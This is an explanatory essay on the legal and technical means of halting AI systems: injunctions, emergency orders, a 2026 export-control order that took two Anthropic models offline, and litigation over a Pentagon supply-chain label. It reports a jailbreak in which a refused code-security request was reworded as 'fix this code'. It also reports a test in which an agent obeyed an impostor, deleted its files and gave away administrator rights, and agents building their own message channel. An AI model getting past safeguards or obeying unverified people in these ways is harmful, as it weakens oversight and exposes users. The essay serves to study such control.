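# Court orders, emergency powers and arbitration against the speed of control over AI systems

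## How AI systems are stopped or moved, and how the law acts quickly

An AI system in use is a set of files and programs running on computers, and the people who run those computers can switch it off, restrict access to it or copy it elsewhere within minutes or hours. Courts, government agencies and arbitrators (private judges chosen by the parties to a contract) also rule on whether an AI system may run, but they usually take days, months or years. Whoever acts first therefore creates the situation that a judge has to deal with later. A dangerous system may keep running while the judge considers the case, and a company or ministry may cut off a harmless one long before anyone neutral examines the reasons.

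Operational control is the practical ability to run, stop, copy or release an AI system, whether or not the law gives a right to do so. It depends on model weights, which are the numbers that make up a trained model, and compute, which is the processors and data centres used to train and run models. Anyone who has a copy of the weights and enough compute can run the model, with or without permission. Weights are stored as ordinary files and can be copied quickly. At full speed, a ten-gigabit connection transfers a one-terabyte file in under fifteen minutes.

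Deployment means making a model available to users. A developer that deploys a model as a service on its own machines can shut it down the same day. If the developer publishes the weights, it can't recall the copies other people have downloaded.

### Where someone can halt a running system

Agents, which are AI systems that plan and carry out tasks over many steps with little human supervision, are the hardest to stop. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a law article on how societies halt dangerous machines, distinguishes the model inside an agent from the program around it. The model only produces output, such as a request to send an email. The program, which is ordinary software, carries out the request using the passwords and digital keys its owner has given it. If a model writes that it refuses to shut down, nothing happens unless the program acts on those words. Engineers can therefore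 stop the program by conventional means, such as revoking a key, closing an account or cutting a connection.

The program and the model often run on different firms' machines, and both depend on processors and electricity that other firms may supply. Perez counts six places where someone can halt a running agent, but halting it at any one of them doesn't stop everything.

| Place | Who usually controls it | What a halt there leaves running |
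|---|---|---|
| The model, which generates new output | The model's provider | Instructions already sent, which the program may still carry out |
| The interfaces to tools and outside services | The deployer, the firm that puts the agent to work | The program, which may retry, choose another tool or find another route |
| The server where the program runs | The deployer or a cloud company | The model, for everyone else who uses it; someone can also restart the program elsewhere |
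| The servers where the model runs | The model's provider | The program, with its requests to tools already under way |
| The processors | The chip maker or a regulator | Chips that customers already have, since export controls govern buying chips and not running them |
| The power supply | The utility or the data centre | Everything the agent has already changed on other systems |

If the provider cuts off the model at noon, after the agent has scheduled forty payments for the evening, the program running the agent still sends them. If the deployer shuts down that program instead, the payments may stop, but a second copy on another host keeps running. Cutting the power stops the local machines but may also corrupt the logs that investigators need to find out what the agent did. None of these measures undoes the messages already sent, the orders already placed or the records already altered.

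An abrupt stop can also cause damage. Perez compares this to a chemical plant, where cutting power in the middle of a reaction can cause the release the operators feared, so trained staff shut the plant down in a fixed order. An AI agent stopped halfway through moving records between two databases may leave both incomplete.

Perez concludes that a dependable halt may need several firms to act together, though none of them has the power to make the others do so. This argument is strong where an agent's parts are spread across companies. It is weaker for a plain chatbot whose weights never leave the developer's own servers, because one company can then stop the whole system. Perez also adds a place missing from the list of six, the shared channel through which a group of agents passes messages, after a July 2026 incident in which agents had built one for themselves.

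The people who can stop a system also need a way to prove who they are, because attackers can exploit a stop command that works for anyone. In one test that Perez describes, an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator rights to a stranger who had only changed his display name to match the owner's.

Some engineers propose processors that would work only while a manufacturer or regulator kept renewing their licence. An AI system running on them would stop by default, instead of running until someone intervenes, as it does today. The longest wait for a halt would be one licence period, though someone would still have to decide, on some evidence, whether to renew.

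### Court orders that come before judgment

The ordinary way to stop another party's conduct is to sue and win. Even straightforward business disputes can take years to reach trial, according to the National Law Review's *Understanding TROs and Preliminary Injunctions* (2026). Courts therefore grant interim remedies, orders that preserve or change the parties' position until the dispute is decided. In the US federal courts, Rule 65 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs the two main kinds, temporary restraining orders (TROs) and preliminary injunctions.

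A temporary restraining order, or TRO, lasts only days. A judge typically grants or refuses it on the first papers, without a hearing, as Executive Functions explains in *Supreme Court Emergency Orders and Trump 2.0*. The judge may even act ex parte, that is, at one side's request and without telling the other. The rule's conditions for this, which Elias, Muller, Rantanen and colleagues (2026) reprint in *Title VIII. Provisional and Final Remedies (Rules 64-71)*, are strict:

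- The person asking must give specific facts, under oath, that clearly show immediate and irreparable injury before the other side can be heard.
- That person's lawyer must certify in writing what efforts they made to give notice, and why the court should not require it.
- The order must carry the date and hour of issue and must lapse within 14 days. The court can extend it once for a like period if it has good cause, and for longer if the restrained party agrees.

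The limit on a temporary restraining order (TRO) was 10 days until December 2009, according to Rijo's *Explaining preliminary injunction* (2026). The restrained party can ask the same court to dissolve the order on two days' notice, but going to a higher court is much harder. Genetin's *Appealable TROs* (2023) describes the rule against appealing a TRO as among the most venerable in federal appellate practice, with narrow exceptions to prevent irreparable injury. For the two weeks, and perhaps four, that the order lasts, usually only the judge who signed it will reconsider it.

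A preliminary injunction lasts until the court decides the case, and a judge may grant it only after notice to the other side. The Supreme Court set the current test in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc.* (2008). The person asking must show all of the following:

- They are likely to win the case in the end.
- They are likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order.
- The balance of hardship between the two sides tips in their favour.
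- The order is in the public interest.

The dispute concerned the US Navy's use of sonar in training off southern California. In February 2007 the Navy concluded that fourteen exercises, running to January 2009, would not significantly affect the environment. Conservation groups sued, arguing that the sonar injured whales and other marine mammals, and a district court banned it. The appeals court first granted a stay, suspending the ban, and then sent the ban back to the district court as too broad. The district court replaced it with restrictions, one of which required the Navy to shut the sonar down whenever a marine mammal came within 2,200 yards of a ship.

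The lower courts had accepted a "possibility" of irreparable harm, but the Supreme Court found that too lenient and required that harm be likely. It then based its decision on the harm to the Navy, because each extra shutdown could mean losing several days of training and a poorly trained force would endanger the fleet. The Court ruled on interim relief on 12 November 2008, some 21 months after the Navy's assessment and about two months before the schedule of exercises ended, when most of the period in dispute had already passed.

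The requirement to show likely irreparable harm suits some AI disputes better than others. Irreparable harm is harm that money cannot compensate for. Rijo gives the disclosure of a trade secret as an example, so the theft of unreleased model weights fits easily. Lost income from a closed account generally doesn't, because a court can award damages later. The requirement fits worst when someone warns that a model might, with a small probability, help to cause a catastrophe. That harm would be irreparable, but the person asking for the order might not be able to show that it was likely.

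According to Justia's summary of the case, Justice Ginsburg's dissent would have let a plaintiff with a very strong case obtain an injunction on a lesser likelihood of harm. The lower courts still disagree about how rigid the test is. Rijo reports that the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, held in 2011 that "serious questions" about who will win can be enough when the balance of hardship tips sharply toward the plaintiff. Other circuits require plaintiffs to satisfy each part of the test separately. The Ninth Circuit's version makes it easier to meet the requirement about who will win, which doesn't help a plaintiff who struggles to prove that harm is likely.

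On 9 March 2026 a federal court used this remedy against AI agents, barring Comet, a browser made by the AI company Perplexity, from operating them inside password-protected Amazon accounts. The court suspended the order for seven days, a common step that gives the losing side time to appeal. Rule 65 requires the winner of an interim order to put up security, in an amount the judge thinks proper, to pay the other side if the order turns out to be wrong. Perplexity asked for a bond of one billion dollars, but the judge refused that figure. The US government never has to give security, so a company that it wrongly restrains has no bond to claim against.

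Rule 65 also limits whom an order can reach. An order binds the parties, their officers, agents, employees and lawyers, and anyone in active concert with them who has actual notice. It must also describe in reasonable detail what the restrained party may not do. These limits matter when applying an order to the six places in the table. An order against an agent's deployer doesn't automatically bind the company that serves the model or the one that owns the data centre. An order only to "stop the agent" leaves unclear which part has to stop.

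### Emergency orders and emergency arbitrators

Executive agencies can sometimes stop an activity without asking a judge first. Emergency orders bind immediately, and any review comes afterwards. Legislatures grant this power unevenly, as Perez shows by contrasting two American safety laws. A federal workplace inspector who finds an imminent danger cannot close the plant, because the Secretary of Labor has to ask a district court for an order. Under the Clean Air Act, the environmental regulator can issue its own order, lasting up to sixty days, when a lawsuit is not practicable.

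Court review after an emergency order takes effect can leave the winner no better off. In 2010, after the blowout of the Deepwater Horizon oil rig, the Department of the Interior halted deepwater drilling for six months. A federal judge blocked the moratorium because the department had assumed that every deepwater rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. The department withdrew its order and issued another with the same effect. The judge held the department in contempt of court, but the appeals court reversed him because it read the injunction as covering only the first order. According to Perez, rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, permits fell sharply and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. It is hard to say how much of this the moratorium caused, since the spill itself also hurt the industry.

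Anyone who loses an AI service to a government order faces two further limits in court. Since *Trump v. CASA* in June 2025, as Rijo explains, a federal court's injunction can go no further than giving complete relief to the people who sued, so one customer can't count on another customer's lawsuit. Federal courts also sometimes cannot consider the merits in full before the events at issue occur or the chance to act passes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The “Interim Docket” or “Shadow Docket”*.

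Companies that have agreed to settle disputes by arbitration can also seek interim relief outside the courts. Because a full arbitral tribunal takes time to form, many arbitration institutions will appoint an emergency arbitrator, a private decision-maker who can grant this relief within days. A customer suspended by a cloud company can use this process if their contract sends disputes to arbitration. But the emergency arbitrator's power comes from that contract and does not extend to a utility or a model provider that never signed it. If the losing side ignores the decision, the winner still has to ask a court to enforce it.

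### Five times, and an invented case

Perez describes the grounding of a faulty aircraft type as a sequence of detection, halt, investigation, fix, validation and conditional return. A shorter list of five times is enough to put a company's cut-off, an agency's order and a court's injunction on the same clock:

- Time to detection runs from the start of the trouble until someone who could act on it finds out.
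- Time to decision runs from then until someone with the power to stop the system decides to use it.
- Time to effect runs from that decision until the system has stopped, moved or restarted.
- Time to review runs from the act until an independent body first rules on it.
- Time to return runs from the halt until the system is back in service.

A court injunction stops a system only after an independent judge has looked at the case, but when a company cuts off a customer or an agency issues an emergency order, the system stops first and review comes later. Interim remedies mostly shorten the time to decision. They do not shorten the time to detection, which can be the longest of the five periods.

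In a hypothetical case, a contractor keeps a clinic's patient records on its own servers, where an AI agent files them. At 2 a.m. the agent starts sending records to an outside address, one a minute. The clinic notices at 8 a.m., when 360 have gone. The contractor believes the transfers are a backup the contract allows and refuses to switch the agent off. The clinic's lawyers ask for a temporary restraining order at noon, a judge signs it at 4 p.m., and the contractor obeys at 5 p.m. That is very fast for a court, but by then 900 records have left, and the order can't bring them back. Even if the judge had ruled the moment the clinic noticed, 360 records would already have left.

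Suppose the company hosting the contractor's servers has an automatic rule against unusual outgoing traffic, which disconnects the server at ten past two, after ten records have been sent. If the transfers were a theft, the rule has protected almost every patient. But if the address belonged to a hospital that was taking in the clinic's patients that night, its doctors are now treating people without knowing their medicines or allergies. In the morning the host stands by its rule, so the contractor goes to court. The same judge, working just as quickly, has the server back on at five in the afternoon. The hospital has gone almost fifteen hours without the records, and damages cannot undo the harm to a patient who was given the wrong drug in that time.

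## The US order that took Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline, June 2026

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter that forced it to switch off two AI models already in use. No judge ruled on the letter before or after it took effect. On 9 June Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme.

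According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model that finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 differed in its safeguards, which included classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block requests that look like hacking.

### Three days from release to shutdown

Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had found a jailbreak for Fable 5, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. Amazon called administration officials on the night of Thursday 11 June to share its report, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.

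Axios and the Financial Times differ on Amazon's part. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, phoned Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on Thursday to warn about Anthropic's models. The Financial Times, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *The Once And Future Fable #3*, reported that Jassy's conversation was on Friday and that he raised broader worries about powerful models.

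Officials spent hours early on Friday trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model, one of them told Axios. A source at Anthropic told Axios that on a call at 1 p.m. Eastern time, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without giving details. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also phoned Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to warn him that a letter was coming. It arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

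| Eastern time, 2026 | Event | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models | |
| 11 June, night | Amazon warns officials | About two days after release |
| 12 June, 1 p.m. | The government gives Anthropic 90 minutes | Less than a day after the warning |
| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | The Commerce Department's letter arrives | 4 hours 21 minutes after the call |
| 12 June, about 10 p.m. | Users lose access | About 4 hours 40 minutes after the letter |
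| 26 June | Commerce allows listed organisations to use Mythos 5 | 14 days after the letter |
| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls | 18 days after the letter |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide | 19 days after the letter |

Fable 5 took more than ninety times as long to come back online as it had taken to go offline. In the hours before the shutdown, Amodei and his colleagues were still arguing with the administration that the jailbreak was simple and that other models could produce the same results, so not all of that time was spent on engineering.

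### The "is informed" letter

Export controls restrict what American companies may send abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs them under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and the Export Administration Regulations. It normally controls a product by publishing a rule or adding the product to a list. BIS can act faster by privately notifying a company, in an "is informed" letter, that it needs a licence for certain transactions. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public notice or comment.

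Commerce had fairly often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular customers in China, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains. Lutnick's letter to Anthropic was far broader, requiring a licence before any export or transfer of either model to any destination, or to any "foreign person" anywhere, including any on Anthropic's staff in the United States. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for a breach, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

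He relied on two provisions. Section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the U.S. Code lets Commerce control emerging technologies that are essential to national security, including through interim controls "such as by informing a person that a license is required for export". An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before.

However, the power to send a quick letter depends on a slower procedure. Section 4817(b)(1) applies to technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)". That subsection requires several agencies to identify the technology together, through a process that includes a notice and comment period. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter published by Rep. Liccardo's office, four House members from both parties asked Lutnick on 18 June whether his department had followed that process and, if not, what allowed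 the department to skip it.

S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House hearing in July that the letter had not gone through an interagency review and had not needed one. He was referring to review by the State, Defense and Energy departments, which must sign off on licence applications. His answer did not address whether anyone had ever identified AI models under subsection (a).

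The other provision, section 744.22 of the export regulations, allows BIS to notify a company individually when there is an "unacceptable risk" that an item will reach military intelligence. The rule covers the military-intelligence services of Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia and Venezuela, and of countries under broader US embargoes. Lutnick gave this risk as his reason, but his order also covered people from other countries, including British engineers and Canadian lawyers. A licence was unlikely too, since BIS reviews applications under this rule with a presumption of denial.

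### Why an order about foreigners stopped everyone

Export law treats showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as sending it to that person's home country, which is known as a "deemed export". So Anthropic couldn't comply just by blocking foreign internet addresses. It also had to exclude foreigners living in the United States, unless they were permanent residents.

Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. R Street, a think tank, points out that a user can open an account on an ordinary cloud service with an email address and disguise their location with a commercial VPN. The order also took effect at once, which left no time to build an identity check, so Anthropic cut off everyone. Because it had never published the models' weights, the cut-off was complete.

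When Amodei called Lutnick that evening and said the order meant the model could not remain available, Lutnick replied, "That's the point," according to a Wall Street Journal report that thezvi quotes. In Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived*, a US official also said that taking the models offline was the goal. The nationality rule therefore served to shut down the service for Americans too, although export law gives Commerce no general power over what Americans use at home.

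It is also unclear whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. A deemed export requires the "release" of technology, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains why a chat with a model may not qualify, since the user receives answers but never sees the weights or the code. BIS wrote in 2016 that potential access to technology alone doesn't count as a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules.

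Commerce's best reply is that chat access allows distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. But the regulations exclude object code, the machine-readable form of a program, from the deemed-export rule, even though a determined engineer can reconstruct something like the source code from it. If the possibility of reverse engineering doesn't make sharing object code a release, the possibility of distillation is a weak reason to treat a chat as one.

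In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Alan Rozenshtein (2026), a law professor at the University of Minnesota, finds the government's authority plausible on its face but doubts that it reached this far. He argues that weights are the clearest example of controlled technology. A control on weights alone would not have affected ordinary customers, who never receive them, but it would have affected Anthropic's foreign employees, who might be the people needed to fix the safeguards. He also notes that in January the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members didn't think existing law already covered it.

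### What the jailbreak showed

The government's complaint was partly about how Anthropic behaved. Officials told Axios that Anthropic knew a jailbreak was possible, released Fable 5 anyway, and then dismissed Amazon's warning. One source said the order would never have come "had Anthropic taken it seriously" and fixed the problem or paused access. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that the jailbreak enabled a working cyber weapon and that the export controls were a last resort after Anthropic refused to fix or withdraw the model.

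Trust was already low. According to Axios, the White House had threatened export controls about two weeks earlier, after learning that Mythos was available to a foreign entity with ties to the Chinese Communist Party. A source close to Anthropic said the entity was a global telecoms company, and that Anthropic had withdrawn the company's access without needing the threat.

Anthropic said the government had approved the release of Fable 5. It complained that the letter gave no specific reason and that officials had supplied only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It argued that such grounds for withdrawing a model used by hundreds of millions of people would stop nearly all new releases if applied to every company.

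The most detailed outside account comes from Katie Moussouris, chief executive of the security firm Luta Security, with whom Anthropic shared Amazon's report. In her account, which thezvi reprints, the researchers took open-source code with known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws, and asked several models, including Fable 5, to review it for security problems. Fable 5 refused. When the researchers reworded the request as "fix this code", the models repaired the flaws. The researchers then worked by hand, in several steps, to produce scripts that check the repairs.

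When Anthropic later repeated the work, less capable models, including its own Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5. More than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company, though Moussouris believed she was the only outside expert who had read Amazon's report.

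This evidence shows that the jailbreak helped the researchers little in that test, but not how much the same wording would achieve on harder code, which is the more serious version of the government's worry. thezvi proposed testing this on real software with an unrepaired flaw that Mythos can exploit and weaker models can't, to see whether someone using the jailbreak on Fable 5 can exploit it. A US official said the government had run its own tests, but at the July hearing Kessler offered no results and referred questions about analysis to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department unit that tests AI models.

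Anthropic has the stronger case on how much danger the report demonstrated, but its decision to keep the model running while the two sides argued is harder to defend. A voluntary pause on Friday afternoon might have lasted a day or two. Even thezvi, who thought the government's claim was nonsense, believed the company should have taken the model down while it made its case.

### Whether a court could have reviewed the order

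Someone harmed by a federal agency usually sues under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets a judge set aside a decision that is arbitrary or breaks the law. Congress has ruled out most such suits over export controls. Section 4821 of title 50, in the U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure* (2024), exempts decisions under the main export-control provisions from the act's sections on public rulemaking and judicial review. Neither of its two exceptions covers letters like Lutnick's.

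A challenger could still argue that Lutnick had exceeded the powers Congress gave him, or that the order violated the Constitution. Such claims are harder to win than an ordinary claim that an agency acted unreasonably, but they had some merit here because the order covered every foreigner in the world, while the rule was about military intelligence in named countries.

Section 4817 also bars Commerce from using its emerging-technology power on anything described in section 1702(b), which protects "informational materials" from US sanctions. A model's answers arguably fall within that term. Legion LegalTech, a small American legal software company, made an argument about informational materials when it sued the government in federal court in Washington on 23 June, eleven days after the letter.

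Legion had used Fable 5 to build its product and employed developers in Canada, according to TechRadar's *Way out of line*. It asked the judge to cancel the order and said it would seek an injunction, The Next Web (2026) reported. It also argued that the order exceeded the government's powers under the export-control act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5 ban* (2026).

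Legion would have had trouble getting an injunction. Lost business rarely counts as irreparable harm, although some judges accept it when the government can't be made to pay damages. The judge would also have had to weigh a claimed threat to national security, the kind of interest that prevailed in the Navy's sonar case. An injunction would have bound the government but not Anthropic, leaving the company to decide whether to switch a model back on for one customer.

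The order never came before a judge. Commerce lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, and Legion dropped its case once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), published by Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion. The case therefore doesn't show how long judicial review would have taken, and the legal questions remain open for the next company that receives such a letter.

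### How negotiation brought the models back

Anthropic had strong reasons not to sue. Ignoring the letter carried criminal penalties, and a lawsuit could have ended talks with the only people who could withdraw the letter. The company was also preparing to go public after a funding round that valued it at $965 billion. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) notes that open hostility with the administration could have endangered the share sale. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court over a separate blacklisting.

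The government wanted the ban to end quickly too. A long ban on a leading model could have damaged confidence in American AI, and allies were unhappy. Britain's prime minister asked the administration to exempt British users, and it refused.

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington, and its technical staff met officials almost every day. At first, the company wanted to show that it had already solved the problem. CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA) rejected its changes as inadequate and demanded more, a US official told Axios. Anthropic then trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

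Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than Fable 5 but came back first because the government could limit who used it. On 26 June Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff. According to Bove, the list had more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time". Fable 5 stayed offline until officials at several agencies had approved the changes.

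Anthropic also promised the government early access to its most capable future models, staff to help test them, and faster warnings about serious jailbreaks. These commitments go well beyond repairing one safeguard and show how much leverage the order gave the administration. But they are poor evidence that the order was necessary, because Anthropic would have had the same reasons to settle if Amazon's report had been worthless.

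### Requests without legal force

The government can also ask a company to stop without ordering it to. It did this in its 1 p.m. call to Anthropic, and the letter followed less than three hours after the 90 minutes ran out. While Anthropic was negotiating, OpenAI held back its new model, GPT-5.6, at the administration's request. News of the delay came on 26 June, and OpenAI released the model 13 days later, on 9 July.

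OpenAI complied under protest, and Axios reported that the company called the government's reviews unsustainable. Perez explains that the request rested on voluntary testing agreements dating back to 2024, and that the executive order on AI President Trump signed in early June expressly did not require approval before release. But OpenAI had just seen a US order take two of Anthropic's models offline. Kessler told Congress in July that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't cooperate.

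The delay did less damage than Anthropic's shutdown, since no customer had built anything on GPT-5.6 yet. It was also much harder to challenge in court, because a company that agrees to wait has no order to contest unless it can show that the request was really a threat. Its customers have even weaker grounds to sue.

Later in 2026 the NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data secret, and to limit anything further to a small team working closely with the agency. The New York Times reported the request on 3 December, several weeks after it was made, citing people familiar with the matter (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, confirmed that the administration had asked for a pause but could not establish whether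 every company had agreed to it.

On 5 December the two companies issued a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) saying that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies said they had promptly reported these to the government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They described no immediate threat to the public, said the newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers were unaffected, and announced no pause in their research.

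VandeHei also reported that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. He compared this to a secret regulatory regime but thought it sensible. There is a good reason for secrecy, because publishing a weakness in encryption helps attackers. But it also means that outsiders can't tell whether an objection was sound or how long a company waited for an answer.

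A research pause doesn't undo existing findings, so OpenAI and Anthropic can only control who learns of them. The companies restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods and the dates of discovery, according to 吕 (2026), in *OpenAI与Anthropic就密码学领域最新进展发表联合声明*, a news brief from the Chinese outlet Yicai. Without those dates, outsiders can't calculate how long the weaknesses were known before the government's public warning on 2 December. Both companies plan to finish moving their systems to the newer standards in the first half of 2027.

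## Anthropic's suits against the Pentagon's supply-chain designation

No judge ruled on the June export-control order, but two courts have ruled on an earlier government action against Anthropic. On 27 February 2026 President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Claude, the company's AI model. The Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, then declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label that lets it shut a supplier out of its systems. A trial court in San Francisco struck the label down, but an appeals court in Washington upheld it. Both rulings could take effect because the Pentagon had applied the label under two separate statutes.

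### From a contract dispute to a ban

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for them prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system picks a target and fires without a person deciding. In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two, because it didn't think Claude was safe for either use.

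On 24 February, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept or be designated a supply-chain risk. He also said he might invoke the Defense Production Act, which would have let him compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

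At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, Trump posted that every agency must "IMMEDIATELY CEASE" using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the Pentagon and others to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing his department to designate the company a supply-chain risk, and that no business working with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic".

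Agencies began cutting off Claude the same day. The government's personnel office blocked access, and the General Services Administration suspended Anthropic's models on the shared AI platform it runs for other agencies. The legal paperwork came later. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, wrote a four-page risk memo on Monday 2 March. Hegseth signed two letters dated 3 March, one under each statute, and Anthropic received them the next day.

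| Date, 2026 | Event | Days since the announcements |
|---|---|---|
| 27 February | Trump and Hegseth announce the bans | 0 |
| 3 March | Hegseth makes the two formal designations | 4 |
| 9 March | Anthropic sues in two courts | 10 |
| 26 March | Judge Rita Lin grants an injunction in San Francisco | 27 |
| 8 April | The D.C. Circuit refuses interim relief | 40 |
| 19 May | The D.C. Circuit hears argument | 81 |
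| 27 August | Lin gives final judgment, mostly for Anthropic | 181 |
| 25 September | The D.C. Circuit rules for the Pentagon | 210 |
| 13 October | Anthropic asks the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case | 228 |

### One label under two statutes

Section 3252 of title 10 of the U.S. Code dates from when Congress feared that buying technology from around the world had left Pentagon networks open to attack. Section 4713 of title 41 comes from a 2018 law on supply-chain security across the government. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) sets out the terms of section 4713. The two statutes overlap heavily but differ on who counts as a threat, when the supplier gets a hearing and which court can review the decision.

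| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | The Secretary of Defense | The head of an agency |
| What it protects | National security systems | The agency's information technology more broadly |
| What counts as a risk | That "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system | That "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Steps before acting | Consult officials, find in writing that milder measures won't do, tell Congress | Make a similar written finding, and give the supplier notice and a chance to respond unless national security is urgent |
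| Where a supplier can sue | A federal trial court | The D.C. Circuit only, within 60 days |

Parloff (2026) explains in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* that Anthropic therefore had to file two suits. The California suit challenged the section 3252 letter, Hegseth's post and Trump's order to the agencies. Lin had no power over the section 4713 letter, and the D.C. Circuit was not reviewing the section 3252 letter. When an agency can cite two such statutes, the supplier has to win in both courts to lift a ban on that agency's own contracts.

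The D.C. Circuit's power to help Anthropic was also limited. That court can review only "covered procurement actions", such as barring a supplier from contracts, and in April the judges asked both sides whether the Pentagon had taken any yet. The government also suggested that the law gave the court no authority to suspend the designation during the case. If the judges had agreed, Anthropic could not have obtained interim relief from the section 4713 designation anywhere, because the law bars other courts from reviewing it. The judges refused interim relief on other grounds and did not decide whether they had that authority.

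### Interim relief in one court and not the other

Anthropic asked Lin for a temporary restraining order. The next day she treated the request as one for a preliminary injunction to give the government time to answer. She still ruled 17 days after the filing, which is quick for a case with this much evidence. Anthropic first saw Michael's memo when the government attached it to its brief, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*.

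At the hearing, Lin asked what law allowed Hegseth to bar contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. The government's lawyer knew of none and agreed that Hegseth's statement had "absolutely no legal effect at all". He said he didn't know why Hegseth had made it. He still would not agree to an order blocking it.

Lin found that Anthropic was likely to win, because the government appeared to be punishing it for criticising the Pentagon in public. She delayed the injunction for seven days to let the government appeal, DW reported. The government appealed on 2 April but didn't ask for an emergency stay. The appeals court for California later put that case on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

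On 11 March, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to suspend the section 4713 designation. The judges refused four weeks later. They called the legal questions "novel and difficult" and did not say who was likely to win, but they set a fast schedule that brought the case to argument in six weeks.

Both courts thought Anthropic was likely to suffer irreparable harm. Lin counted a violation of constitutional rights as irreparable in itself. She also relied on the company's unrebutted estimate that the bans would cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue. The D.C. Circuit saw the harm as mainly financial but still irreparable, because Anthropic could not recover its losses from the government even if it won.

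The judges disagreed about what to weigh against that harm. The D.C. Circuit called the risk to Anthropic "relatively contained" because it was financial and fell on one company. The court weighed that risk against the prospect of judges managing how the military obtained AI during an armed conflict, and it thought a stay would force the Pentagon to keep dealing with a supplier it didn't want.

That last step is open to doubt. Lin's injunction expressly left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude by ordinary lawful means, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with the transition. A stay would have blocked the Pentagon's ban on contractors bringing Anthropic into Pentagon work. Lin thought ordinary procurement rules could deal with subcontractors. The D.C. Circuit didn't discuss that alternative in April.

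### Notice before the ban or after it

In her final ruling, Lin held that the Constitution entitled Anthropic to notice and a chance to respond before the bans, since the government had not shown that they were urgent. She thought advance notice would have made a difference. The main concern in Michael's memo was that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation, but Anthropic gave unrebutted evidence that it cannot access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it. In court, the government dropped that concern and argued instead that a future version might contain hidden changes.

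Lin also found that Hegseth had skipped steps required by section 3252. The statute requires him to tell Congress which milder measures he considered and why they wouldn't work. In his letters to the committees, he said only that none were available.

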